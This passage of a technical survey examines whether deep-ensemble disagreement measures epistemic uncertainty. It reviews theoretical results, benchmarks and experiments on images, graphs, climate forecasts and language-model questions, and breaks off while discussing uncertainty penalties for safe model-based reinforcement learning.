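This is good evidence that disagreement within an ordinary ensemble can fail to reveal ignorance. It is weaker evidence that the random priors produce the right amount of disagreement, because exploration needs only enough to make the agent visit a state.

### When training has one best answer

An ordinary deep ensemble does not use draws from a prior, and all its members train on the same data. Young proves two results about what its spread measures, each for a different kind of training.

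The first result applies when training has a single best predictor. In the noisy version of the locked-drawer example, the drawer coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Suppose we train several networks on many simulated drawers, half with each kind of coin, to predict the drawer coin from tosses of the fair coin. A 50% forecast of heads has the lowest expected log loss, so every well-trained network gives 50%.

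The networks then agree completely, so the entropy decomposition labels all 0.693 nats aleatoric. The correct split is 0.325 nats aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. In an ensemble drawn from the posterior, about half the members would predict 90% and the other half 10%.

Young trained an ensemble of eight small networks on this problem ten times. The ensembles' mutual information fell from 0.231 nats near the start of training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the early disagreement came from the random starting weights, not from the coin.

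The result holds only if the class of networks contains the best predictor and training reaches it. Young applies it to networks that train on a stream of tasks and then learn a new task from examples in their input. An ordinary deep ensemble instead trains once, on one dataset. If that dataset contains no tosses of the drawer coin, the loss doesn't favour any forecast for that coin, so the members have no common answer to converge on.

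A single network could represent the missing uncertainty if it trained on pairs of tosses, as Johnson and colleagues propose. After one head from the drawer coin, the correct forecast for a second head rises from 50% to 82%. Their formula turns this rise into a variance of 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which matches the variance of a chance of heads that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Comparing networks misses this uncertainty because they all give the same average, even though a network can learn to represent it.

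### When many answers fit the data

Young's second result concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the only training example has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and an outcome of 3. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ has no effect on the training error.

For a new input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, each member predicts 3 plus the starting value of $w_2$. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance between members is $\alpha^2$. A Bayesian whose prior for each weight has standard deviation $\tau$ has a variance of $\tau^2$ for the same prediction. With $\tau = 1$, the ensemble's variance is a hundred times too small if $\alpha = 0.1$ and nine times too large if $\alpha = 3$.

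For any number of weights and any new input $x$, the two variances are

$$\text{ensemble: } \alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of the new input that lies in directions the training inputs don't cover. With 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, Young's simulated ensembles matched the first formula with a median error of 1.9%. They gave the Bayesian variance only when $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$.

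Young concludes that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure, and that the true epistemic uncertainty does not appear in the formula for either case. This seems too strong for linear regression. The ensemble variance and the Bayesian variance differ by the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which is the same for every input, so they rank inputs in the same order. The ensemble's spread is also zero exactly where the data determine the prediction. Someone could use this ensemble as it is to choose the most uncertain tenth of cases for human review, but not to find out how large the uncertainty is.

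An ordinary deep ensemble resembles the second case more than the first, because it usually has far more weights than examples and trains on one fixed dataset. But deep networks aren't linear, and practitioners often stop training early or use *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. In the example above, weight decay would leave a single best answer, with $w_2$ at zero. Every member would eventually reach it, and the spread would vanish. Osband and colleagues' recipe avoids this by pulling each member towards a different prior draw. Young places ordinary ensembles somewhere between the two cases.

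### Mistakes that every member shares

Ensemble members with the same architecture, data and regularisation can also make the same mistake. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, shows whether the decomposition counts the resulting error as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the car's braking distance has a true mean of 30 metres and a variance of 4, but regularisation leaves every network predicting 33 metres. If each network also estimates the variance of the outcome, the estimate that best fits the data is 4 + 3² = 13. The ensemble therefore gives an aleatoric variance of 13 and an epistemic variance of zero, when the correct values are 4 and 9.

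Jiménez and colleagues show this on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations. On the left, where its predictions were worst, it gave a high estimate of the noise and a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that an ensemble misses part of the variance. A network's prediction depends on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and on which training examples it happened to get. The members of a deep ensemble share their training examples, so their spread reflects only the seeds. To measure both effects, the researchers drew 20 datasets from the same simulated process and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten underestimated the total variance because it captured only the part due to the seeds.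 Every other method they tested also gave estimates that were too low overall.

They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. This is a sensible default, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold. In Young's linear example, the estimate exceeds the true value when the scale of the starting weights is large enough.

### Random seeds compared with resampled data

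*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It compares them with the *bootstrap*, a statistical method for measuring how much an estimate would change with different data. Researchers usually can't collect new datasets, so the bootstrap gives the existing examples random weights, refits the model, and repeats this many times.

They prove that as the data grow, the ratio of the mutual information calculated from bootstrapped models to the Bayesian value tends to 1. For a coin tossed $n$ times, both values are close to $1/(2n)$ nats, whatever the coin's bias (unless it always lands the same way). That gives 0.005 nats after a hundred tosses.

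With little data, the bootstrap can fail badly. If a coin has landed heads twice in two tosses, every reweighting of those tosses predicts heads with certainty, so the mutual information is zero. A forecaster who started with a uniform belief about the coin's bias would have 0.104 nats after the same tosses. Reweighting can't produce an outcome that the data don't contain, and Osband and colleagues added random priors with this weakness in mind.

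Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the random seeds and a part due to resampling the data. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted copies of the dataset, and a deep ensemble of 25 on the original. They did the same for the other datasets, with ten in place of 25 for ImageNet. The table gives the slopes of their fitted lines, which compare the typical size of each quantity with the part due to seeds.

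| Dataset | Training examples | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The deep ensemble also ranked the test cases in almost the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of an estimate that is correct in the long run. In their results, an ensemble captures nearly 90% of the bootstrap estimate for CIFAR-10, but only about half for skin lesions, the smallest dataset.

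The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It assumes that the model class contains the true process and that the data can identify a single best set of parameters. Under those conditions, training that finds the best fit would give the same predictions from every seed, so a deep ensemble would have no spread and the correct estimate would come entirely from resampling. In the experiments, however, the seeds contributed more than the resampling on every dataset. This suggests that the networks were far from the conditions under which the bootstrap is known to be right. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are tenuous for deep networks.

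They also suggest that practitioners who want less uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. This is reasonable advice, but it shows that the seed part is an unusual measure of ignorance. If the forecasts of single networks have a variance of 0.04 across seeds, the average of ten networks has a variance of only 0.004. Averaging takes more computing time, but it removes most of the variation due to seeds without anyone learning anything new about the world.

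### Epistemic collapse

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that disagreement was small when a flexible model had seen few examples, though it should be large there if it measured ignorance. They trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the networks' width and the amount of data. They also tested *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random units of one network and treats each resulting prediction as if it came from a different ensemble member.

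On the digits, the epistemic estimate fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks were made wider. On the photographs, wide networks trained on little data had some of the lowest estimates, although Fellaji and Pennerath expected the estimate to peak there. In a further test with a standard image-recognition network, the estimate rose until the training set reached about a thousand photographs, then began to fall.

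Adding parameters doesn't always make a model's predictions more uncertain. A Bayesian's uncertainty about predictions depends on the prior, and the surplus units that Rügamer studied make the weights more uncertain without affecting any prediction. Fellaji and Pennerath expected uncertainty to rise with the number of parameters because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. The fall in uncertainty with width could still be legitimate in some cases, but the low estimates from tiny training sets are harder to defend.

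They also affected the detection of unfamiliar pictures. For wide networks trained on few photographs, the estimate was lower on average for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones, so using it to tell them apart was worse than guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on many photographs. Wide networks trained on many photographs detected unfamiliar pictures well.

#### Averaging inside a network

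Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation based on averaging. Suppose we train several ensembles and treat each one as a single model that outputs its average forecast. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between them disappears. If single networks give forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 16 networks have a standard deviation of 0.05, and averages over 64 have one of 0.025. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but averaging within each ensemble hides their disagreement.

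Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treating them as separate models and then grouping them into ensembles of two to twelve. Larger groups had less mutual information on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers and were slightly worse at detecting them.

Kirsch then suggests that a wide network may work like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. If so, several wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and their disagreement would shrink for the same reason. To look for an ensemble inside a single wide network trained on digits, Kirsch searched for ten subsets of its weights that each classified digits well but differed from one another as much as possible. These ten smaller networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks.

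As Kirsch says, this fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The search rewarded the subsets for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found. Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which every network supposedly learns the same function whatever its starting weights. They do so only if the untrained networks all give the same outputs, such as zero. Otherwise they behave like Young's linear models, and their initial differences survive wherever the data don't correct them. Kirsch describes the connection to this theory as speculative.

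The collapse also does little harm in some cases. As Kirsch widened networks trained on digits, their mutual information fell, but they became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, so the ranking remained useful even though the scale of the estimate changed.

#### Networks that smooth over a graph

*Graph neural networks* work on data such as road maps and molecules, and compute the prediction for each point from its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed on any of them.

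On classification tasks, an ensemble gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network, compared with about 20% in earlier work on images. On most regression tasks the gain was around 5%. Nearly all of that gain came from averaging the predictions. When Vieira and colleagues kept the averaged prediction but replaced the ensemble's variance with that of one randomly chosen member, performance barely dropped on two of the three regression datasets they examined.

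The clearest failure was on a map of traffic speeds, where the networks had to fill in the speeds between sensors. The table gives each method's average log loss (lower is better).

| Method | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant forecast, but was so overconfident that its log loss was much worse. The uncertainty of the Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of smooth functions, grew with distance from the sensors. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the sensors.

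Vieira and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain the agreement. Suppose every member matches the measured speeds at two sensors ten steps apart. If a member's deviation from the ensemble average can change by at most 1 km/h per step, that deviation can't exceed 5 km/h anywhere between the sensors. Their theorem replaces this fixed limit with a measure of how smooth the predictions are across the whole graph. Graph networks tend to make smooth predictions because they combine information from neighbouring points, so the bound on their disagreement tends to be small.

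This agreement is appropriate if speeds change smoothly, but if the speed drops sharply at a junction between two sensors, all the members will probably miss the drop. The bound also can't be the whole explanation, since the Bayesian graph network had the same tendency to smooth its predictions and still gave much better estimates.

### What a small ensemble cannot express

Part of the collapse may come from the arithmetic of small ensembles. Christensen and colleagues show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that an ensemble with $N$ members can't produce certain combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whatever its members predict.

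Suppose an ensemble's average prediction for a photograph is 1% "dog" and 99% "cat", which gives a total entropy of 0.056 nats. With a hundred members, all of this entropy could be epistemic, if one member is certain of "dog" and the other 99 are certain of "cat". With ten members, that is impossible, because a single member certain of "dog" would raise the average to 10%. Ten members with this average disagree most when nine are certain of "cat" and the tenth gives "dog" a 10% chance. The tenth member's own entropy then counts as aleatoric.

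| Members | Lowest possible aleatoric part | Highest possible epistemic part | Highest possible epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 42% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.056 | 100% |

The missing combinations all have an aleatoric part below $\ln(2)/N$, which is 0.069 nats for ten members. When the ensemble is very confident, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part. Christensen and colleagues prove the location of the missing region's boundary only for two classes. For more classes, it is a conjecture supported by their simulations.

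They tested the effect on image networks with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, both parts of the uncertainty shrank, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest network. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share. Larger networks make more confident predictions, which brings them into the region where the limit matters. But the limit doesn't explain why they become more confident, and it can't explain a low epistemic estimate when the total is high. Christensen and colleagues say the limit isn't the only cause of the collapse.

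Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average, even when their members are exact draws from the posterior. Two draws for the trick coin agree half the time, so their average mutual information is 0.347 nats instead of 0.693. Five draws average 0.577. The *jackknife* can reduce this bias by recalculating the estimate with each member left out in turn and using the results to predict what a larger ensemble would give. This corrects for having too few members, but not for disagreement that the training procedure never produces.

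### What the spread tracks and how to check it

Ensemble spread measures how much a prediction depends on whatever differed between the training runs, which in an ordinary deep ensemble is only the random seed. A wide spread shows that the data and training procedure together didn't determine the prediction, which is often a good reason for caution. A narrow spread is weaker evidence of knowledge, because the runs may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as weight decay or a shared tendency to smooth.

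Designers can change what differs between training runs. Wang and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were trained with different emphasis on the hardest examples detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary deep ensembles did. This doesn't show that the amount of disagreement between members correctly measures their ignorance.

A user can test how much an estimate depends on the training procedure by changing settings that carry no information about the world, such as the scale of the starting weights, the width of the networks and the number of members. If doubling the starting weights quadruples the epistemic variance without changing the predictions' accuracy, as in Young's linear models, the absolute size of that variance has no meaning. Retraining on resampled data shows roughly how much the ensemble misses by training every member on the same examples.

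The more demanding test is to withhold a whole group of cases, such as all the patients from one clinic, and compare the spread with the ensemble's errors on that group. If the noise is known, perhaps from repeated measurements, the user can subtract its variance from the mean squared error of the average prediction. If that leaves 9 and the variance between members averages 1, the variance between members is nine times too small for this group. Multiplying every variance by nine may be a reasonable correction if the variances rank the cases correctly. But multiplying can't correct the estimate for the cars whose braking distance every member predicts to be 33 metres, because the variance there is zero.

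## Whether the two estimates come apart in experiments

Separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates are of little use unless each tracks the quantity it is meant to measure. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because an ordinary dataset has only one label per input. One label is not enough to determine how noisy the outcome is or how wrong the model is about it, so researchers rely on proxies for these quantities.

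### Stand-ins for the unknown truth

Researchers usually use disagreement between people as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. If 35 people label a picture "cat" and 15 label it "dog", the entropy of their labels is 0.611 nats, and researchers treat that as the picture's true aleatoric uncertainty. This assumes that people disagree exactly as much as the picture warrants, but they disagree too much when they are careless and too little when they share a misconception.

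Researchers test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by mixing familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and checking whether the estimate is higher on the unfamiliar ones. This assumes that epistemic uncertainty is higher for inputs unlike the training data, which isn't always true. *JUCAL* gives the example of a relationship known to be linear, which can justify confident predictions far from the data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ideal score for this task is how common an input is among the unfamiliar cases divided by how common it is among the familiar ones. That ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on how much the model has learned.

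Researchers can also invent the process that generates the outcomes, so that they know both quantities. The results then apply to a real problem only as far as the invented process resembles it.

Researchers can also compare the two estimates without ground truth by computing their rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the correlation is close to 1, the second estimate adds almost nothing to the ranking.

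### The 2024 benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the first large comparison of this kind, with nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, they used the entropy decomposition to split the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

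The two estimates should correlate somewhat, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so a model has less to learn from where the labels are noisy. To find out how much of the correlation this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the entropy of human labels with the models' epistemic estimates under a related decomposition. That correlation was at most 0.45, and they attributed the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the formulas.

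Two estimates, the entropy of a single ordinary network and the *Mahalanobis* score, did have a correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a network's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training classes. It was the best at detecting corrupted photographs and had no correlation with human disagreement. However, it was the only method tuned on photographs with the same level of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level higher. A low correlation is also easy to achieve, since a random score would be uncorrelated with entropy too.

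The figure of 0.45 now looks too low to be a general limit. Mucsányi and colleagues had to use a model's estimate in place of its true error, and noise in either measurement weakens a correlation. Paplhám and colleagues instead calculated the error as the distance between each network's forecast and the distribution of human labels. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between this error and the true noise was 0.87.

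A network trained on one label per picture tends to be confident everywhere, which helps explain such a high figure. Suppose it gives "cat" 99% on a picture that 70% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog. The noise is 0.611 nats, and the network's excess log loss is 0.778 nats. On a picture that everyone calls a cat, the noise is zero, and the same forecast has an excess loss of only 0.010 nats. Both quantities are higher on the first picture, so perfect estimates of them would also rise and fall together.

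This weakens the case against the estimates on CIFAR-10, though it doesn't show that they are right. Paplhám and colleagues also examined two datasets on which the network's total error and its avoidable error clearly differed, so separate estimates could have helped someone choose which cases to leave unanswered. But for the typical method, the best combination of its two estimates came only 4% closer to the ideal choices than its better single estimate on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other.

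### Questions with several right answers

Language models provide a harsher test. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define a model's epistemic uncertainty as its actual error. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of answers and $p$ is the model's, then

$$-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p(y) = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

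When a model divides its probability equally between two answers, its uncertainty is entirely epistemic if only one answer is right and entirely aleatoric if both are equally right.

Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question has a single right answer, a model that spreads its probability widely must have a large error, so the spread is a reliable sign of epistemic uncertainty. They also prove that this guarantee disappears when several answers can be right. For any forecast over $K$ answers, the error is then zero under one possible true distribution over the answers and at least $\ln K$ under another.

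To test this, they needed questions with known answer distributions, which they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so they treated 67% Elsa and 33% Anna as the true distribution. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They then measured how often an estimator correctly identifies which of two questions the model has the larger error on. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the range over six small open models.

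| Estimator | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Small network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

On the most ambiguous questions, several estimators did worse than guessing.

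The Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time has an error of 0.88 nats by this measure, although a user who asked for one princess would be satisfied. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach such frequencies with unlimited data, though other text collections gave similar distributions. The proof doesn't depend on the counts, and it applies to every method that uses only the model's answer probabilities, whatever the size of the model. The proof doesn't cover Johnson and colleagues' training on pairs of answers, because a forecast of pairs contains more information.

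Other researchers try to measure the ambiguity separately. One weakness of Hou and colleagues' clarification method is that a model that doesn't know the answer may change it with each clarification for no good reason. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore estimates ambiguity from the possible meanings of the question instead, and reports that this detects ambiguous questions better. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, for every model and dataset tested. So the distinction was useful even where the scores alone didn't capture it, although some of the predictors had to be trained on questions that people had already marked as ambiguous.

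### When both quantities are known

Tomov and colleagues' definition measures actual error, which can be zero by luck even when a model knows nothing.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this by averaging the error over every truth that is still possible given the data. Suppose that, given the data and the right prior, a car's mean braking distance is equally likely to be 28 or 32 metres, and the model predicts 33. Its squared error is 25 if the true mean is 28 and 1 if it is 32, so the average is 13. This is the variance of the two possible means, 4, plus the squared gap between the prediction and their average, 3² = 9. Ensemble spread could at best reveal the 4, not the 9 that comes from the model's bias.

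They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes from known random functions with known noise. They combined each dataset with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage, and tested 17 methods on the resulting 312 regression tasks.

The true noise and the true variance of the plausible functions had a rank correlation of 0.42. The estimates of a deep ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, slightly lower than the truth, and most other methods were within 0.15 of it. The extreme case was a method based on decision trees, whose two estimates had a correlation of 1.00. (The formula used in deep evidential regression has this effect whenever the number of virtual observations hardly varies.)

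Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, who also co-wrote the 2024 benchmark, conclude that the entanglement is less severe than that benchmark suggested. However, if the model's bias counts as epistemic, every method they listed gave estimates that were more strongly correlated than the true uncertainties. The result also doesn't carry over directly to classifying photographs. In regression, a network can predict a mean and a noise level independently, but a very confident classifier has little total entropy to divide between the two uncertainties, so both must be small. A dataset full of easy pictures will therefore make the two estimates more correlated.

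Comparing each estimate with the true value of its own target is more informative. The rank correlation between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic ones. Two methods based on Gaussian processes had the highest epistemic correlations, and an evidential network had one of the lowest. The methods whose estimates were least entangled were not the most accurate.

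Because they knew the true values, Wizgall and colleagues could also test whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good stand-in for estimating epistemic uncertainty well. They trained the methods on white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimates rose for red ones. Most red wines are chemically far from white wines, and the methods that detected them best were largely those that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best. But when the researchers kept only red and white wines equally far from the training data, ensembles came first and the two most accurate methods did barely better than guessing. Detecting one kind of unfamiliar input well is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect another.

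### Cases in which the two estimates behave differently

Some studies have successfully used the two estimates for separate purposes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that predicts a few concepts, such as food and service, from a restaurant review, then predicts the rating from those concepts. Each concept has five small predictors, and the variance between their predictions is the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate is a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree.

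When the researchers divided the reviews at the median of each estimate, accuracy was as follows.

| | Low aleatoric | High aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic | 56.6% | 65.3% |

High epistemic uncertainty was associated with more errors, but high aleatoric uncertainty was not. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.785 with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown.

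The researchers then replaced some of the predicted concepts with the correct values. Correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Correcting "irreducible" uncertainty can help because a correction supplies information that wasn't in the review, as an added feature does. These figures need checking, though, because the paper describes correcting the top five concepts and these reviews have only four, so both strategies should have corrected all of them. On a second dataset, with twenty concepts, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points.

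This is good evidence that a designer can build two signals that behave differently, but weaker evidence for the decomposition formulas, because one signal came from an output trained directly on human disagreement. Without that output, the correlation with disagreement fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as for an ordinary ensemble of concept models.

In their El Niño study, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) used no such labels. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climates to predict the phase of El Niño up to two years ahead. For the climate the networks were trained on, the average entropy of their forecasts matched what climate scientists already know. For example, it rose for forecasts that spanned the northern spring, which are notoriously difficult.

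When the ensembles made forecasts for a warmer future, the networks began to disagree more around 2040, as the forecasts got worse. Disagreement rose less in an ensemble trained on simulations of the future. The aleatoric estimate was misleading for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, where it fell slightly even though the errors had grown.

McAfee and Barnes used the first estimate to study which forecasts are inherently difficult, and the second, disagreement, to detect that the climate had moved away from the training data. They don't recommend disagreement as a measure of how large the errors will be. Disagreement rose by similar amounts for every starting phase, while the forecasts worsened most when they started from La Niña. Disagreement also can't detect a change in how the ocean responds if the inputs look the same. Most of these results are averages over many months and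 simulations, and finding a pattern in averages is easier than flagging a single bad forecast.

Calibration also provides favourable evidence. *JUCAL* adjusts an ensemble with two numbers, one for the members' confidence and one for the spread between their predictions. Suppose two networks both predict 70% for one input, but 50% and 90% for another. Both pairs average 70%, so adjusting only the average treats the inputs alike. Doubling the spread on the log-odds scale leaves the first pair at 70% but changes the second to 25% and 96%, which average 61%. On text classification tasks, *JUCAL* reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. The spread therefore contained information missing from the average, whether or not it correctly measured ignorance.

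### Whether disagreement finds more errors than the total

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether disagreement, used as a measure of ignorance, is better than total entropy, which includes it, for choosing which predictions a person should check. They simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 classifiers and supposed that reviewers could check 10% of the cases. In all 40 settings, ranking by disagreement caught fewer errors than ranking by total entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

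For example, suppose two networks both give one of two labels a probability of 50%. Their disagreement is zero, but their guess will be wrong half the time. If they instead give 80% and 100%, their disagreement is 0.075 nats, but their guess will be wrong only one time in ten if the average of 90% is right. Unlike ranking by total entropy, ranking by disagreement would make reviewers check the second case first, even though the first is more likely to be an error. Even a perfect epistemic estimate would have this problem, because reviewers looking for errors should care about those from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

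Bernardino and Aparicio also asked whether disagreement adds any information about errors once the average forecast is known. In a simplified version of their model, they proved that this added information shrinks in proportion to the size of the ensemble. With more members, disagreement becomes a clearer sign that a case is unusual, but the members' individual noise also averages out, so whether a case is unusual has less effect on the final answer.

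That last step follows from their assumptions, since they gave each classifier independent noise and trained no real networks. On truly unfamiliar inputs, such as El Niño in a warmer climate, averaging doesn't remove the errors that come with disagreement, and the extra signal might be more useful.

### Choosing an estimator by its performance

In their benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the disagreement-based scores the theory recommends for detecting unfamiliar inputs were often not the best at it. They concluded that "there is no general uncertainty", and that practitioners should define their task precisely, choose the estimator that performs best on it, and stop asking which kind of uncertainty that estimator measures.

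Later results support this advice. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well they identified avoidable error. This ranking had a correlation of at most 0.18 with the rankings for detecting unfamiliar pictures and for choosing training data. On one group of image datasets, even the true avoidable error worked only about as well as chance, or worse, for choosing which examples to label. A picture can have a large avoidable error but be so unlike the others that labeling it does little to improve the model's predictions on other pictures. Grünefeld and colleagues found that their combined estimate was the best predictor of correct answers on a test full of popular misconceptions, but was near chance on plain factual questions.

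Paplhám and colleagues' position is closer to the defence of the two-way split than it seems. They ask researchers to name the decision that an estimate should serve, but they still define epistemic uncertainty as the model's avoidable error. Two of the co-authors, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, defend the split.

The pragmatic position is weakest when the task has no benchmark. Suppose a hospital installs a new kind of scanner and has no scans from it with confirmed diagnoses. It can't test which estimator performs best on those scans, so it has to rely on results from other data. But such results often don't transfer. On nine of the thirteen tasks in the 2024 benchmark, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less, and the Mahalanobis score was no longer the best when the corruption became one level stronger.

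To decide which benchmark is most like its own problem, the hospital has to consider why the classifier might fail. If the new scans are blurry, the closest match is a test with ambiguous images; if they are sharp but look different from the old ones, it is a test with a change of equipment. This choice still relies on the distinction between noise and ignorance. So even if the hospital doesn't claim that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, it needs some account of where its errors will come from.

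The hospital could also start with total uncertainty, for which the choice of method matters less. On ImageNet, most methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and they did nearly as well when image corruption pushed accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, their performance declined along with accuracy. The hospital would still need doctors to read the first few hundred scans, including some with low estimated uncertainty.

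## What an agent avoids when it is penalised for epistemic uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can help a hospital decide which scans a doctor should read, and it can also help an agent decide what to do. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In the model-based version, it also learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to, so it can try thousands of plans in the model and carry out only the best one. Designers who care about safety also have the agent predict a cost for harmful outcomes, and they set a limit on that cost.

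An agent that searches for the best plan tends to pick plans that look better in its model than they really are. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls this *model exploitation*. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an extreme example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a model on images of a simulated car in a setting with two forbidden zones, one of which the car never entered. For a drive into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. An agent planning with this model could treat driving into the zone as harmless.

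The usual remedy is an uncertainty penalty. The agent may take an action only if

$$\text{predicted cost} + w \times u \le \text{limit}$$

where $u$ is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

### Three actions

Suppose the five members of an ensemble each predict the chance that an action causes harm, and each harm counts as 1. The limit is 0.2, the weight is 1, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions.

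| Action | Predicted chance of harm | Average | Spread | Average plus spread | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% from all five | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| B | 0% from four, 50% from one | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 2% from all five | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | Yes |

For a single use, A and B are equally risky. Each has a 10% chance of harm and a total variance of 0.09. All of A's variance is within the members, while B's is split into 0.05 within them and 0.04 between them.

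The difference appears when the agent repeats the action, as with the hundred bets on the fair coin and the trick coin. If the five members are equally likely hypotheses, the number of harms in $n$ uses has a variance of

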